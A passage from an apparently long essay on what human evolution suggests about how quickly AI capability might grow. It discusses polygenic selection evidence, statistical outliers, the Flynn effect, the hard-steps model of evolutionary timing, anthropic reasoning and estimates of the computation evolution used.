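Akbari and colleagues looked for such a shift using polygenic scores. Geneticists compare the DNA of many thousands of living people to estimate how much each genetic variant raises or lowers a trait, such as a result on an intelligence test. They then add up these small effects to get a person's score. They can calculate a score for anyone whose DNA is available, including a farmer who died 6,000 years ago.

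The average score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, here among living people. The scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63, respectively. Nearly all the change came before about 2,000 years ago. Patel rounds the first figure up to a full standard deviation.

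These numbers describe polygenic scores, not the ability of ancient people. Current scores explain perhaps a tenth of the variation in test results, so nobody can convert 0.74 into test points without guessing what happened to all the variants the scores leave out.

Migration can also produce a false trend. When the researchers tested the score for height without correcting for ancestry, they found an overwhelmingly significant change that vanished after the correction. Even a small remaining error could matter when a score combines hundreds of variants, so they repeated the schooling analysis with effects measured in East Asians, whose history of migration is unrelated to Europe's, and found the same rise. They also used effects from family studies, which differences in ancestry or parental wealth can't bias. The rise remained but was only just significant, with p-values between 0.015 and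 0.029. Iain Mathieson, who led the laboratory's first survey of this kind in 2015, told Zimmer that he found the evidence on combined scores less convincing than the evidence on single variants.

Even if the rise is real, it is unclear what selection was favouring. Variants that now raise the chance of smoking have been getting rarer in Europe for 10,000 years, but Zimmer points out that Europeans have had tobacco for only about 460. Those variants must have had some other effect, and the same may be true of the variants for schooling and test results. Many of these overlap with variants that reduce the risk of diabetes, so selection might have been acting on metabolism. The researchers couldn't tell whether the trend in the schooling variants came from their effects on cognition or on other traits such as persistence. They found no trend in the variants for brain volume.

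Polygenic scores are also hard to compare between populations. A variant in a score often has no effect itself but tends to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. Hawks explains that this connection differs between populations, including past ones, so a score that works in modern Britain may mean little elsewhere. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) quotes a writer who concluded, nine days after the preprint appeared, that hunter-gatherers had been "much duller" than farmers. It replies that the checks geneticists have developed, such as family studies, undermine genetic explanations of the differences in average test scores between racial groups.

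The ancient DNA is therefore consistent with a modest genetic change in average ability over the last 10,000 years, in one part of the world. It provides little evidence about the previous 290,000 years. And since the trend had almost stopped by 2,000 years ago, it can't explain why modern science began 400 years ago.

### Outliers from ordinary variation

Populations don't need new genetic variants to produce exceptional people. Twin studies in rich countries attribute roughly half of the variation in adult test results to genetic differences, which are spread over thousands of variants with tiny effects.

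In a simple model, 10,000 variants affect a trait, each has a frequency of 50%, and every copy adds one unit. Each person has two chances to inherit each variant, so the average person carries 10,000 helpful copies out of a possible 20,000. The standard deviation is √(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 71 copies. About one person in 3.5 million reaches five standard deviations above the average, which takes roughly 10,354 copies. That is 51.8% of the possible copies instead of 50%, and all of these variants are also found in ordinary people.

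The same example shows how selection can move an average without any variant spreading to the whole population. To raise the average by 0.74 standard deviations, each variant's frequency only has to rise from 50% to 50.26%. Such changes are far too small to detect individually, so Akbari and colleagues had to add them up.

Sums of many small independent effects follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. We can use it to compare the roughly five million people who may have been alive just before farming with the eight billion alive today, assuming both populations have the same average and spread.

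| Distance above the average | Share of people | Expected number among 5 million | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 740 | 6,750 | 10.8 million |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 32,000 | 158 | 253,000 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1.4 | 2,300 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 in 1 billion | 0.005 | 8 |

A population 1,600 times larger has thousands of people at a level that one or two people reach in the smaller one. But its most extreme member is only a little more than one standard deviation further from the mean.

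If a million people lived in each of the roughly 11,500 generations between the first *Homo sapiens* and farming, there were about 11.5 billion people. The model predicts that about 11 of them were at least six standard deviations above the mean. Even if half died in childhood, a handful of adults as naturally gifted as anyone alive today would have spent their lives hunting and gathering.

Combinations like these don't last, because each parent passes on a random half of their variants. If half the variation in a trait is heritable, and one parent is five standard deviations above average while the other is average, their child is expected to be only 1.25 standard deviations above average. Most new outliers have less exceptional parents, who are far more numerous.

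The model is least reliable at the far end of the curve. If the forager average were half a standard deviation lower, one-fifteenth as many people would exceed today's five-standard-deviation mark. Genetic variants might also interact instead of adding up, and couples often resemble each other, which produces more outliers than random pairing. Test designers scale intelligence scores to fit a normal distribution and try the tests out on a few thousand people, so observed scores can't test the model at this extreme, and a score six standard deviations above average has no agreed meaning.

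### Test scores and achievement

A rank such as one in a billion doesn't measure how much more a person can do. Achievement in science is far more unequal than test results. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that writing a paper depends on about eight factors that multiply together, such as spotting a good problem and knowing when to stop. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each would be about 26 times (1.5⁸) as productive. Someone with a modest advantage in several abilities can therefore seem to have a different kind of mind.

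Test scores are somewhat related to achievement, even near the top. In long-running American studies of mathematically gifted children, those who scored highest at 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than others in the top 1%. But tests miss a great deal. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high scores and followed them for life. None won a Nobel Prize, but two children his testers had turned down, Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. Nobel Prizes are so rare that this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a score as a measure of genius.

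### Inherited knowledge

Joseph Henrich, whose copying model links skill to population size, argues that people owe their success mainly to what they learn from one another. His interview with Patel opens with the claim that raw intelligence does not explain human success. Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and ate a fern called nardoo. The Yandruwandha people also ate nardoo, but they prepared it in ways that removed a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers did not know all the steps and grew weaker even though they ate plenty. Both died, but their companion John King survived with the Yandruwandha's help.

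One person would find it hard to invent such techniques. In the Amazon, people scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc over several days to remove cyanide. Someone who left out a step might notice nothing wrong for years, because the poisoning is slow. Henrich concludes that people do well to copy respected elders faithfully even when nobody can explain why a method works. Cumulative culture can then improve the method through small changes and lucky mistakes.

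A group can also lose knowledge without changing biologically. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-western Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and they went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how. This is good evidence that a change in what a group knows can change what it can do within a generation.

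Henrich's main example of the effect of population size is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there with one of the simplest toolkits on record. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both disappear from archaeological sites by about 3,500 years ago. In 2004, Henrich argued that the population was too small to maintain the more difficult techniques.

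Critics dispute both the losses and their cause. The anthropologist Dwight Read thought that the environment mattered more than population size, and that the Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life. Other archaeologists have suggested that people gave up fish because seals and shellfish provided more energy for the effort. Some of the mainland technology that Tasmanians lacked may have spread only after the separation, in which case they never lost it. Tasmanians also began travelling to offshore islands in the last few thousand years, which doesn't fit a general decline in skill. Because Tasmania is one island with a thin archaeological record, it is weak evidence about the effect of population size, but the argument that individuals depend on inherited knowledge doesn't require it.

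Einstein's work illustrates that dependence. In 1905 he explained a formula for the radiation from hot objects that Max Planck had already found, and his special theory of relativity dealt with conflicts between established theories of motion and light. His general theory used a geometry of curved space that nineteenth-century mathematicians had developed. A forager with the same brain would have had none of this work to build on, nor even written numbers.

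### A century of rising test scores

The twentieth century is a test of how far ability, or at least performance, can rise without genetic change. In the 1980s, the political scientist James Flynn showed that average results on intelligence tests had been rising in many countries, while testers kept resetting the average to 100. The rise was about three points a decade, which over a century is 30 points, or two standard deviations.

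Selection can't have caused this. With four generations in a century, the average would have had to rise by half a standard deviation in each. If half the variation is heritable, parents would have had to average a full standard deviation above the rest of their generation, as if only the top 38% had children. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence that selection in Iceland during the last century made variants for longer schooling rarer.

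Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found further evidence by comparing brothers' scores in Norwegian military records. Younger brothers at first scored higher than their older brothers and later scored lower, by about as much as scores rose and fell in the whole population. Because brothers have the same parents, the cause must have been something in their surroundings, such as schooling, health or habits of thought.

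But the rise probably overstates how much people's reasoning improved. By today's standards, an average adult of 1910 would score around 70, a level that now suggests an intellectual disability, yet people then ran farms, shops and governments. The largest gains came on abstract puzzles and the smallest on vocabulary and arithmetic. Modern schools and jobs give people more practice at sorting things into abstract categories, which helps with the puzzles. The rise is also a change in the average, so it doesn't explain why two children in the same classroom turn out so differently.

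### How much evolution did it take to produce von Neumann?

One common argument for a fast takeoff is that getting from an ordinary human brain to John von Neumann's took almost no further evolution. This is true in the sense that von Neumann's parents had ordinary human genetic variants, and no extra period of selection came between their brains and his.

Evolution could probably have made such people common, too. Suppose that parents in each generation were on average 0.2 standard deviations more able than the rest, and that half the variation was heritable. The average would rise by 0.1 standard deviations per generation and be six standard deviations above today's average after 60 generations, or 1,500 years, if variation did not run out and the extra ability had no serious drawbacks. Selection can take a trait far outside its original range. For example, plant breeders at the University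 of Illinois started selecting maize for oil in 1896 and raised the oil content from about 5% to about 20% within a century.

No such rise happened in people, which suggests that greater ability brought little reproductive benefit, or that the genetic variants behind it had other drawbacks. In either case, ordinary humans were never at the limit of what their type of brain could do. Moravec suspected this when he called abstract thought a new trick that people have not yet mastered.

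"Almost no effort" is also misleading because, if six standard deviations is the right level, about a billion people had to be born for each one who reached it. Von Neumann's variants were also the result of everything that had happened to the human genome before him, and no further evolution was needed because so much had already occurred.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* draws a stronger conclusion from Einstein's example, that near his level a small increase in intelligence must bring a large increase in what a mind can do. It argues that he was only somewhat better at reasoning than other leading physicists but achieved far more. Several readers replied that this confuses ability with being first, since a physicist who is slightly quicker than everyone else gets all the credit for a discovery. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics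 of special relativity by 1905, and someone else would probably have completed the theory within a few years. This objection is weaker for general relativity, where Einstein was much further ahead of other physicists.

Another reply was that evolution never optimised people for abstract physics, so slight changes to a brain could easily make it much better at that one task. If so, the jump from an ordinary person to Einstein reflects how poorly most people are suited to physics, and a system already optimised for it might not be able to make a similar jump.

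If much of the difference between a forager and Einstein comes from education and knowledge passed down by earlier generations, we learn little about brains from comparing them. That difference took a great many people thousands of years to produce, and biological evolution contributed little to it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has used the role of culture to argue against a fast takeoff.

To isolate the effect of a better brain, we have to compare people who had the same chance to learn. Einstein and Marcel Grossmann attended the same lectures in Zurich, and Einstein prepared for his exams from Grossmann's notes. In 1912 Grossmann, by then a professor of mathematics, introduced Einstein to the geometry he needed for general relativity. Only Einstein saw what to do with it, but neither of them would have developed the theory without that geometry.

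## Does the short final stretch show that the last steps were easy?

We normally assume that a job that takes a builder a day is easier than one that takes a year. Brooks's argument about reason and language relies on this assumption, and so does every version of the argument that runs from ape to Einstein. There are two reasons to distrust the comparison. First, only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the record. Second, the earlier steps may have taken so long largely because they couldn't happen until conditions on the planet changed.

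### Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that the evolution of sonar in bats and dolphins is evidence that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. We can't infer the same about intelligence from its evolution in humans, because every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, even if this almost never happens. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

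Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two extreme cases, one where human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life and one where it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, intelligent beings would find that every step needed to produce them had succeeded on their planet, so our existence doesn't obviously show which case is true.

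How long an event took is only partial evidence of how unlikely it was. An unlikely event should take a long time to happen, but we see only the planets where it happened before time ran out.

### Five locks in five hours

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to how long a star lasts, so it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence normally took about that long to evolve. If it normally took much less time, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

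Carter proposed that intelligence takes so long to evolve because evolution has to pass one or more hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. His candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

Yudkowsky illustrates the model with a crowd of lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks in order, but some of the locks take ten hours on average and others take a hundred. A few lucky people open all five in time, and they spend no longer on average on the hundred-hour locks than on the ten-hour ones.

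To see why, suppose people try combinations on a lock at random for one hour, with the same chance of success in every minute. If the lock takes ten hours to open on average, about 9.5% of them succeed, after an average of 29.5 minutes. If it takes a hundred hours, about 1% succeed, after an average of 29.95 minutes. Success is almost ten times rarer with the harder lock, but the people who succeed take almost the same time.

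Easy locks do stand out from hard ones. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), in which the average times to open the five locks range from 0.01 to 100 hours and people have one hour to open them all. In a typical success, the two easiest locks take 0.005 and 0.087 hours, and the other three take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32. We could identify the two easy locks from these times, but we couldn't rank the other three by difficulty.

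The general result takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening in any year, once the steps before it are complete. The probability density for a wait of tᵢ years is then

λᵢ e^(−λᵢtᵢ).

If the step is very hard, λᵢtᵢ is close to zero for every wait short enough to fit into the habitable period, and the density is almost exactly λᵢ. For a whole sequence of n hard steps, it is

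λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ.

The waits have dropped out. The λs determine how rarely a planet succeeds, but among successful planets every sequence of waits that fits into the habitable window T is equally likely. This is the same as dropping n points at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and by symmetry each gap has an average length of

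T/(n + 1).

The first gap is longer than t only if all n points miss the first t years, which has a probability of (1 − t/T)ⁿ. The other gaps follow the same distribution, so any given gap is shorter than t with probability

1 − (1 − t/T)ⁿ.

The approximation is less accurate for steps that are barely hard, but Hanson's simulations with steps of mixed difficulty gave nearly the same result.

The last gap is the time that remains before the planet becomes uninhabitable, so we can use it to estimate n, the number of hard steps. Carter thought that five billion years out of ten remained, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models predicted that Earth would support complex life for only about another billion years, and Watson's (2008) best guess was four steps. Shulman and Bostrom put the maximum at seven, citing Hanson's calculation that with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful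 planets would have as much time left as Earth. This is a weak reason to set the limit at seven, because with twelve steps the figure would still be about 7%.

### Is the final stretch long enough for a hard step?

Suppose that there were five hard steps and that the habitable window is five billion years. The expected gap is 5 billion/6, or about 830 million years. The chance that a given gap is shorter than the 6.5 million years since the human–chimpanzee split is

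1 − (1 − 0.0013)⁵ ≈ 0.0065,

or 0.65%. The table gives the chance of completing a hard step by today if it first became possible at various earlier dates.

| Step first possible with | Time since then (years) | 3 hard steps in all | 5 hard steps | 7 hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems | 600 million | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Mammals | 220 million | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| Primates | 70 million | 4% | 7% | 9% |
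| Human–chimpanzee split | 6.5 million | 0.4% | 0.65% | 0.9% |

The final stretch is therefore very unlikely to contain a hard step that first became possible when the stretch began. Yudkowsky draws the same conclusion about the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. He considers a hard step between mouse-like ancestors and humans improbable but not quite impossible.

The same formula gives a different answer for the origin of life. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes a 2002 argument that life must be fairly likely to arise on other planets because it arose quickly on Earth. Hanson had already objected to this kind of reasoning in 1998. If life appeared about 400 million years after it became possible, the formula gives a 34% chance of a gap that short with five hard steps, so the origin of life could easily have been one of them.

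The figure of 0.65% does not rule out one hard step in the final stretch. If the decisive change, perhaps one that made grammar possible, could have happened in any animal with a complex brain, then the wait for it began hundreds of millions of years ago and only ended in the final stretch. Its recent date would be expected, because observers appear soon after the last hard step, whenever that is. But a second hard step in the final stretch would need another gap of less than 6.5 million years. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that there was at most one hard step after the human–chimpanzee split, whereas Yudkowsky describes the way from chimpanzee-level intelligence to humans as apparently "smooth sailing".

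A step that is far from hard may also not be quick. A step that takes 20 million years on average would finish within 6.5 million years about 28% of the time, so the short final stretch is poor evidence about whether the typical wait is 2 million years or 20 million.

All these results assume that the steps have to come in a fixed order, that each has a constant chance of happening each year, and that life never loses a step after completing it. Life could lose a step if, for example, an asteroid killed every species that had completed it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, though they think plausible rates of catastrophe would make only a modest difference.

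They also describe a kind of luck that the timing would not reveal. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare type can develop into a human-level brain, and whichever type comes first prevents the others from evolving. Most planets would then get stuck with the wrong type. The few lucky ones would have a history of quick, steady progress, and their inhabitants might wrongly conclude that intelligence is easy to evolve.

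### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Observers must find that intelligence evolved at least once on their planet, but they need not find that it also evolved in distant branches of the animal kingdom. Shulman and Bostrom therefore use convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar abilities, as evidence that the selection effect can't easily distort.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can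 recognise themselves in mirrors.

There was therefore probably no hard step between the first simple brains and brains like these. But all three animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and that ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made intelligence possible later. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Nervous systems themselves might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

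The abilities of these animals may also depend on methods that can't be extended much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare the animals with chess programs, which beat every human player but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. Elephant brains, with most of their neurons in the cerebellum, are built differently from ours.

Shulman lists three explanations that fit the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from simple brains. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and that of a human. Or the common ancestor may have been lucky enough to have a type of brain that was easy to extend.

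The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence doesn't rule out the first explanation. Humans already fill the role of dominant tool user and have driven many species extinct, so the first species to reach this level may normally prevent others from following. Neanderthal brains grew in parallel with those of our own lineage, which is some evidence against a hard step late in the final stretch, but not against one before the two lineages separated.

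### Two rules for reasoning about your own existence

Shulman and Bostrom's overall answer depends on whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers disagree about this, and there are two main rules for deciding it.

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You wake up knowing all this, but you haven't yet seen your room number.

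Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. Everyone wakes up in a room whichever way the coin lands, so heads and tails are still equally likely. If you then discover that your room number is ten or lower, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone created after heads has such a room, but only 1% of those created after tails do.

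Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist. When you wake up, you should therefore consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels this factor of 100, so the odds return to even.

If we reason by self-sampling, our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every member of an evolved civilisation would make the same basic observation. We therefore have to rely on evidence from timing and from other animals. Shulman and Bostrom think this evidence gives mixed and perhaps moderate support to the view that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve.

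The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Under this assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are vastly more observers like us than if it evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of those planets. Even if all other evidence favoured the second case by a trillion trillion to one, we should still be almost certain of the first. The late arrival of humans and the lack of visible aliens limit how easy the evolution of intelligence can be, but intelligence would still have to be fairly common.

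Many people find this conclusion too strong to draw from the mere fact that they exist. Under the same rule, anyone who gives any chance at all to the universe being infinite and full of observers like us must become certain that it is. The two rules give different answers about how often intelligence evolves in the universe as a whole, and neither directly shows how much of the difficulty lay in the last 6.5 million years.

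### How rare intelligence might be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They chose a list of steps and estimated how hard each one was, instead of assuming that the steps were hard and asking how many there were. Their longest list had four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

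They assumed almost nothing about the average waiting times, allowing any value from about five minutes to ten billion billion years and treating each tenfold range as equally likely. They then compared these possibilities with dates from the fossil record, and corrected for the fact that we could only observe a planet where every step was finished in time.

With three steps, leaving out sexual reproduction, they started with a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence. Taking the dates into account lowered that probability to 0.2% and gave a 94% probability that the planet's chance is below one in a trillion. The dates are strong evidence against very short average waits, but we can't tell from them whether the average wait is a trillion years or a billion trillion.

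For the same reason, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the average wait for any step were capped at about 40 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than one-in-ten chance of success. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this cap unrealistically low, but they accept that their own is arbitrary. They also accept that the Self-Indication Assumption would greatly undermine their conclusion.

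Even if they are right, the hard part may not have come near the end. In the three-step version, the step to intelligence starts with complex cells 1.8 billion years ago and includes the evolution of animals, nervous systems and everything since. Most of the difficulty could lie in any of these.

A hard step could have ended in the final stretch. Some linguists think human language depends on a single operation that combines two items into one, which people can repeat to build sentences of any length. If that operation required several particular gene variants, each useless without the others, our ancestors would have had to wait for all of them to spread by chance. Other researchers think selection built language gradually, as it built the eye, in which case no single long wait was necessary.

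### Waiting for oxygen

Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligence would have been greatly delayed if it normally evolves quickly. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can suggest many possible reasons. They argue that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major change happened fairly soon after conditions on Earth allowed it.

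They start by questioning whether events that seem to have happened only once were really improbable, since small groups can die out without leaving a trace. For example, the ancestor of plants and algae gained the ability to use sunlight by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but they now know that an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three *Paulinella* species that use sunlight are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out about them.

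A successful group can also prevent the same step from happening again, by occupying all the available habitats or by changing the planet. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and organisms later ended those conditions by releasing oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins or other primates, before *Homo sapiens* drove its rivals to extinction.

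Oxygen is also their main example of a condition that life had to wait for. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4–2.2 billion years ago, and the level settled near today's only about 420–400 million years ago.

| Development | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | When Earth reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed; after 2.4–2.2 billion years ago |
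| Humans | 53–59% | About 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | About 88% | About 400 million years ago |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. On these estimates, the air could not have supported people for the first 91% of Earth's history. This undermines Carter's assumption that life's chance of producing people was constant throughout that history.

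But oxygen doesn't explain all of the delay. There was enough oxygen for complex cells about half a billion years before their oldest widely accepted fossils, and enough for people 400 million years before people existed. Mills and colleagues suggest that temperature, nutrients and other conditions also mattered. They say they haven't disproved the hard-steps model.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a late rise in oxygen. They assumed that land vertebrates couldn't evolve until 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until land vertebrates existed. These assumptions made short waits more plausible, but they still found a probability of more than 60% that the chance of intelligence is below one in a trillion. This result again depends on assuming in advance that waiting times could be enormous.

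### Are the even gaps a coincidence?

Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He distinguishes hard steps from fixed delays, changes in conditions that make a step possible, and one-off chances that never return if missed. He accepts that any particular step might have been delayed until conditions improved, because nobody knows enough to rule it out. But he objects that the theory doesn't explain the overall pattern.

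The major changes in the history of life are separated by roughly similar intervals, and about the same amount of time remains before Earth becomes uninhabitable. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, and Hanson thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. Mills and colleagues themselves report an average interval of 840 million years between their five candidate hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The model predicts an interval of 830 million years for five steps in five billion years.

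That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any five events spread over most of Earth's history will have an average interval of roughly this length. The variation between intervals is a better test, and the model predicts equal gaps only on average. If five points are placed at random on a line of five billion years, the shortest gap averages about 140 million years and the longest about two billion. Only about 4% of such placements have no gap shorter than 400 million years. The real intervals differ by a factor of only two or three, so they are more even than hard steps would normally produce. One possible reason is that researchers chose the candidates from a long list of important events, and some researchers treated even spacing as a requirement.

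Hanson's other objection is that civilisations visible from far away are extremely rare, arising by his estimate about once per million galaxies. If intelligence evolves easily on planets like Earth, something else must explain that rarity. It could be an unlikely one-off event early in a planet's history, or an obstacle we haven't yet reached. Mills and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they point out that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signs of technology, so the failure to find any is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests.

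### What the length of the prelude measures

If complex cells and animals had to wait for oxygen or other conditions, the billions of years before they appeared may show how slowly the planet changed but very little about how hard they were to evolve. They might have been no harder to evolve than the step from ape to human. Similarly, if a builder waits eleven months for a permit and then builds the house in one, we can't infer that building it was eleven times easier than getting the permit, because the waiting took no effort.

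The comparison fails for a different reason if the hard-steps model is right. The long intervals then do contain extremely difficult steps, but their lengths depend on the habitable window and the number of steps. One of these steps could be a million times harder than another and still take about the same time on a planet where intelligence evolves. The final stretch would probably be much easier than the hardest step, but we can't use the ratio of four billion years to six million to work out how much easier.

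If people became possible only when there was enough oxygen, about 400 million years ago, the final stretch is about 1.6% of the relevant time instead of 0.16%. Even those 400 million years may include a good deal of waiting for the right conditions. If hominin brains grew only once the extra size was worth the energy, a change in climate or diet may have determined how quickly the final stretch went too.

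## How much searching did evolution do, measured in computation?

Years are a poor measure of how much searching evolution did, partly because a lack of oxygen may have held life back for many of them. Generation times also differ. A thousand years contain 40 human generations, but more than 50,000 generations of a worm that breeds every week, so evolution tests far more variants in some lineages than in others over the same period. Some writers instead try to estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the search.

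Programmers already run small searches of this kind, called evolutionary algorithms. The computer makes many variants of a program, tests them all, and makes altered copies of the best. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) measures the computation used in such a search by adding up the arithmetic operations needed to train and test every variant. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) also counts operations instead of time, because time depends on the hardware and how busy it is.

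FLOP measures total operations and FLOPS measures operations per second, so a machine running at 10 FLOPS for a minute performs 600 FLOP.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Testing candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. In natural evolution, a brain is tested as an animal grows up, learns and tries to survive, so Shulman and Bostrom counted the neurons that a computer would have to simulate rather than the organisms. This leaves out bacteria and similar cells, which number more than 10³⁰ but have no neurons.

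About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has almost a million neurons and a fruit fly about 100,000, while many smaller insects have only a few thousand. To get a deliberately high estimate, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴. They multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons.

They then supposed that the computer had to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, and so had to run a billion times faster than life. If simulating one neuron takes c FLOPS, the speed required is

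10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c = 10³⁴ × c FLOPS.

The value of c depends on how detailed the simulation is. Multiplying the speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷, converts it into a total.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron (c) | Speed needed for one year (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many neurons simulated as a group | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ – 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
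| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate parts in each neuron | 1.2–12 billion | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ – 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches their stated inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small and should be 10³⁴. It would be 10³¹ only if simulating a neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second. Perhaps they subtracted the reduction for the least computationally demanding neuron model twice. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) repeats the range without correcting it.

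The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress in computer speed would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach about 10³¹ FLOPS, their published minimum, in a century, but it would take about 120 years to reach the corrected minimum of 10³⁴.

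### The final stretch's share

Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at fewer than 10⁷ people, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all. If we generously assume that hominins had this many neurons throughout the 6.5 million years since the split from chimpanzees, the final stretch contains

10¹⁸ × 6.5 × 10⁶ = 6.5 × 10²⁴ neuron-years.

The whole billion years contain 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ years = 10³⁴ neuron-years. The final 6.5 million years therefore account for less than a billionth of the neuron-years, even though they are 0.65% of the time.

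By this measure, evolution got from an ape to a human with a tiny fraction of the testing it had done before, which supports the idea that the last steps were easy once an ape existed. But every one of those tests used a brain that already had working senses, memory and control of the body, so someone starting without an ape's brain could not complete the last steps with so little testing.

The share is also tiny because most of the neurons belonged to animals that were not our ancestors, and a useful mutation in an ant, for example, could not spread to our lineage. If we count only our own ancestors since the first primates, and assume that their population stayed constant and that they averaged 5 billion neurons before the split and 40 billion after it, then the period after the split contains about 45% of their neuron-years. The true figure is probably lower, because smaller animals usually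 live in larger populations, but it would still be far above a billionth.

Counting every animal makes sense if you have to rerun the whole search without knowing which branch will lead to humans, but it's a bad way to estimate how much testing our own branch needed.

Having more animals alive at once also can't substitute for more generations. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* quotes an argument that running many independent searches and keeping the best result is much less useful than running one search for many times as long. Hominins had about 260,000 generations, each able to build on the last, and no number of insects living at the same time could have replaced those generations.

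### Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP

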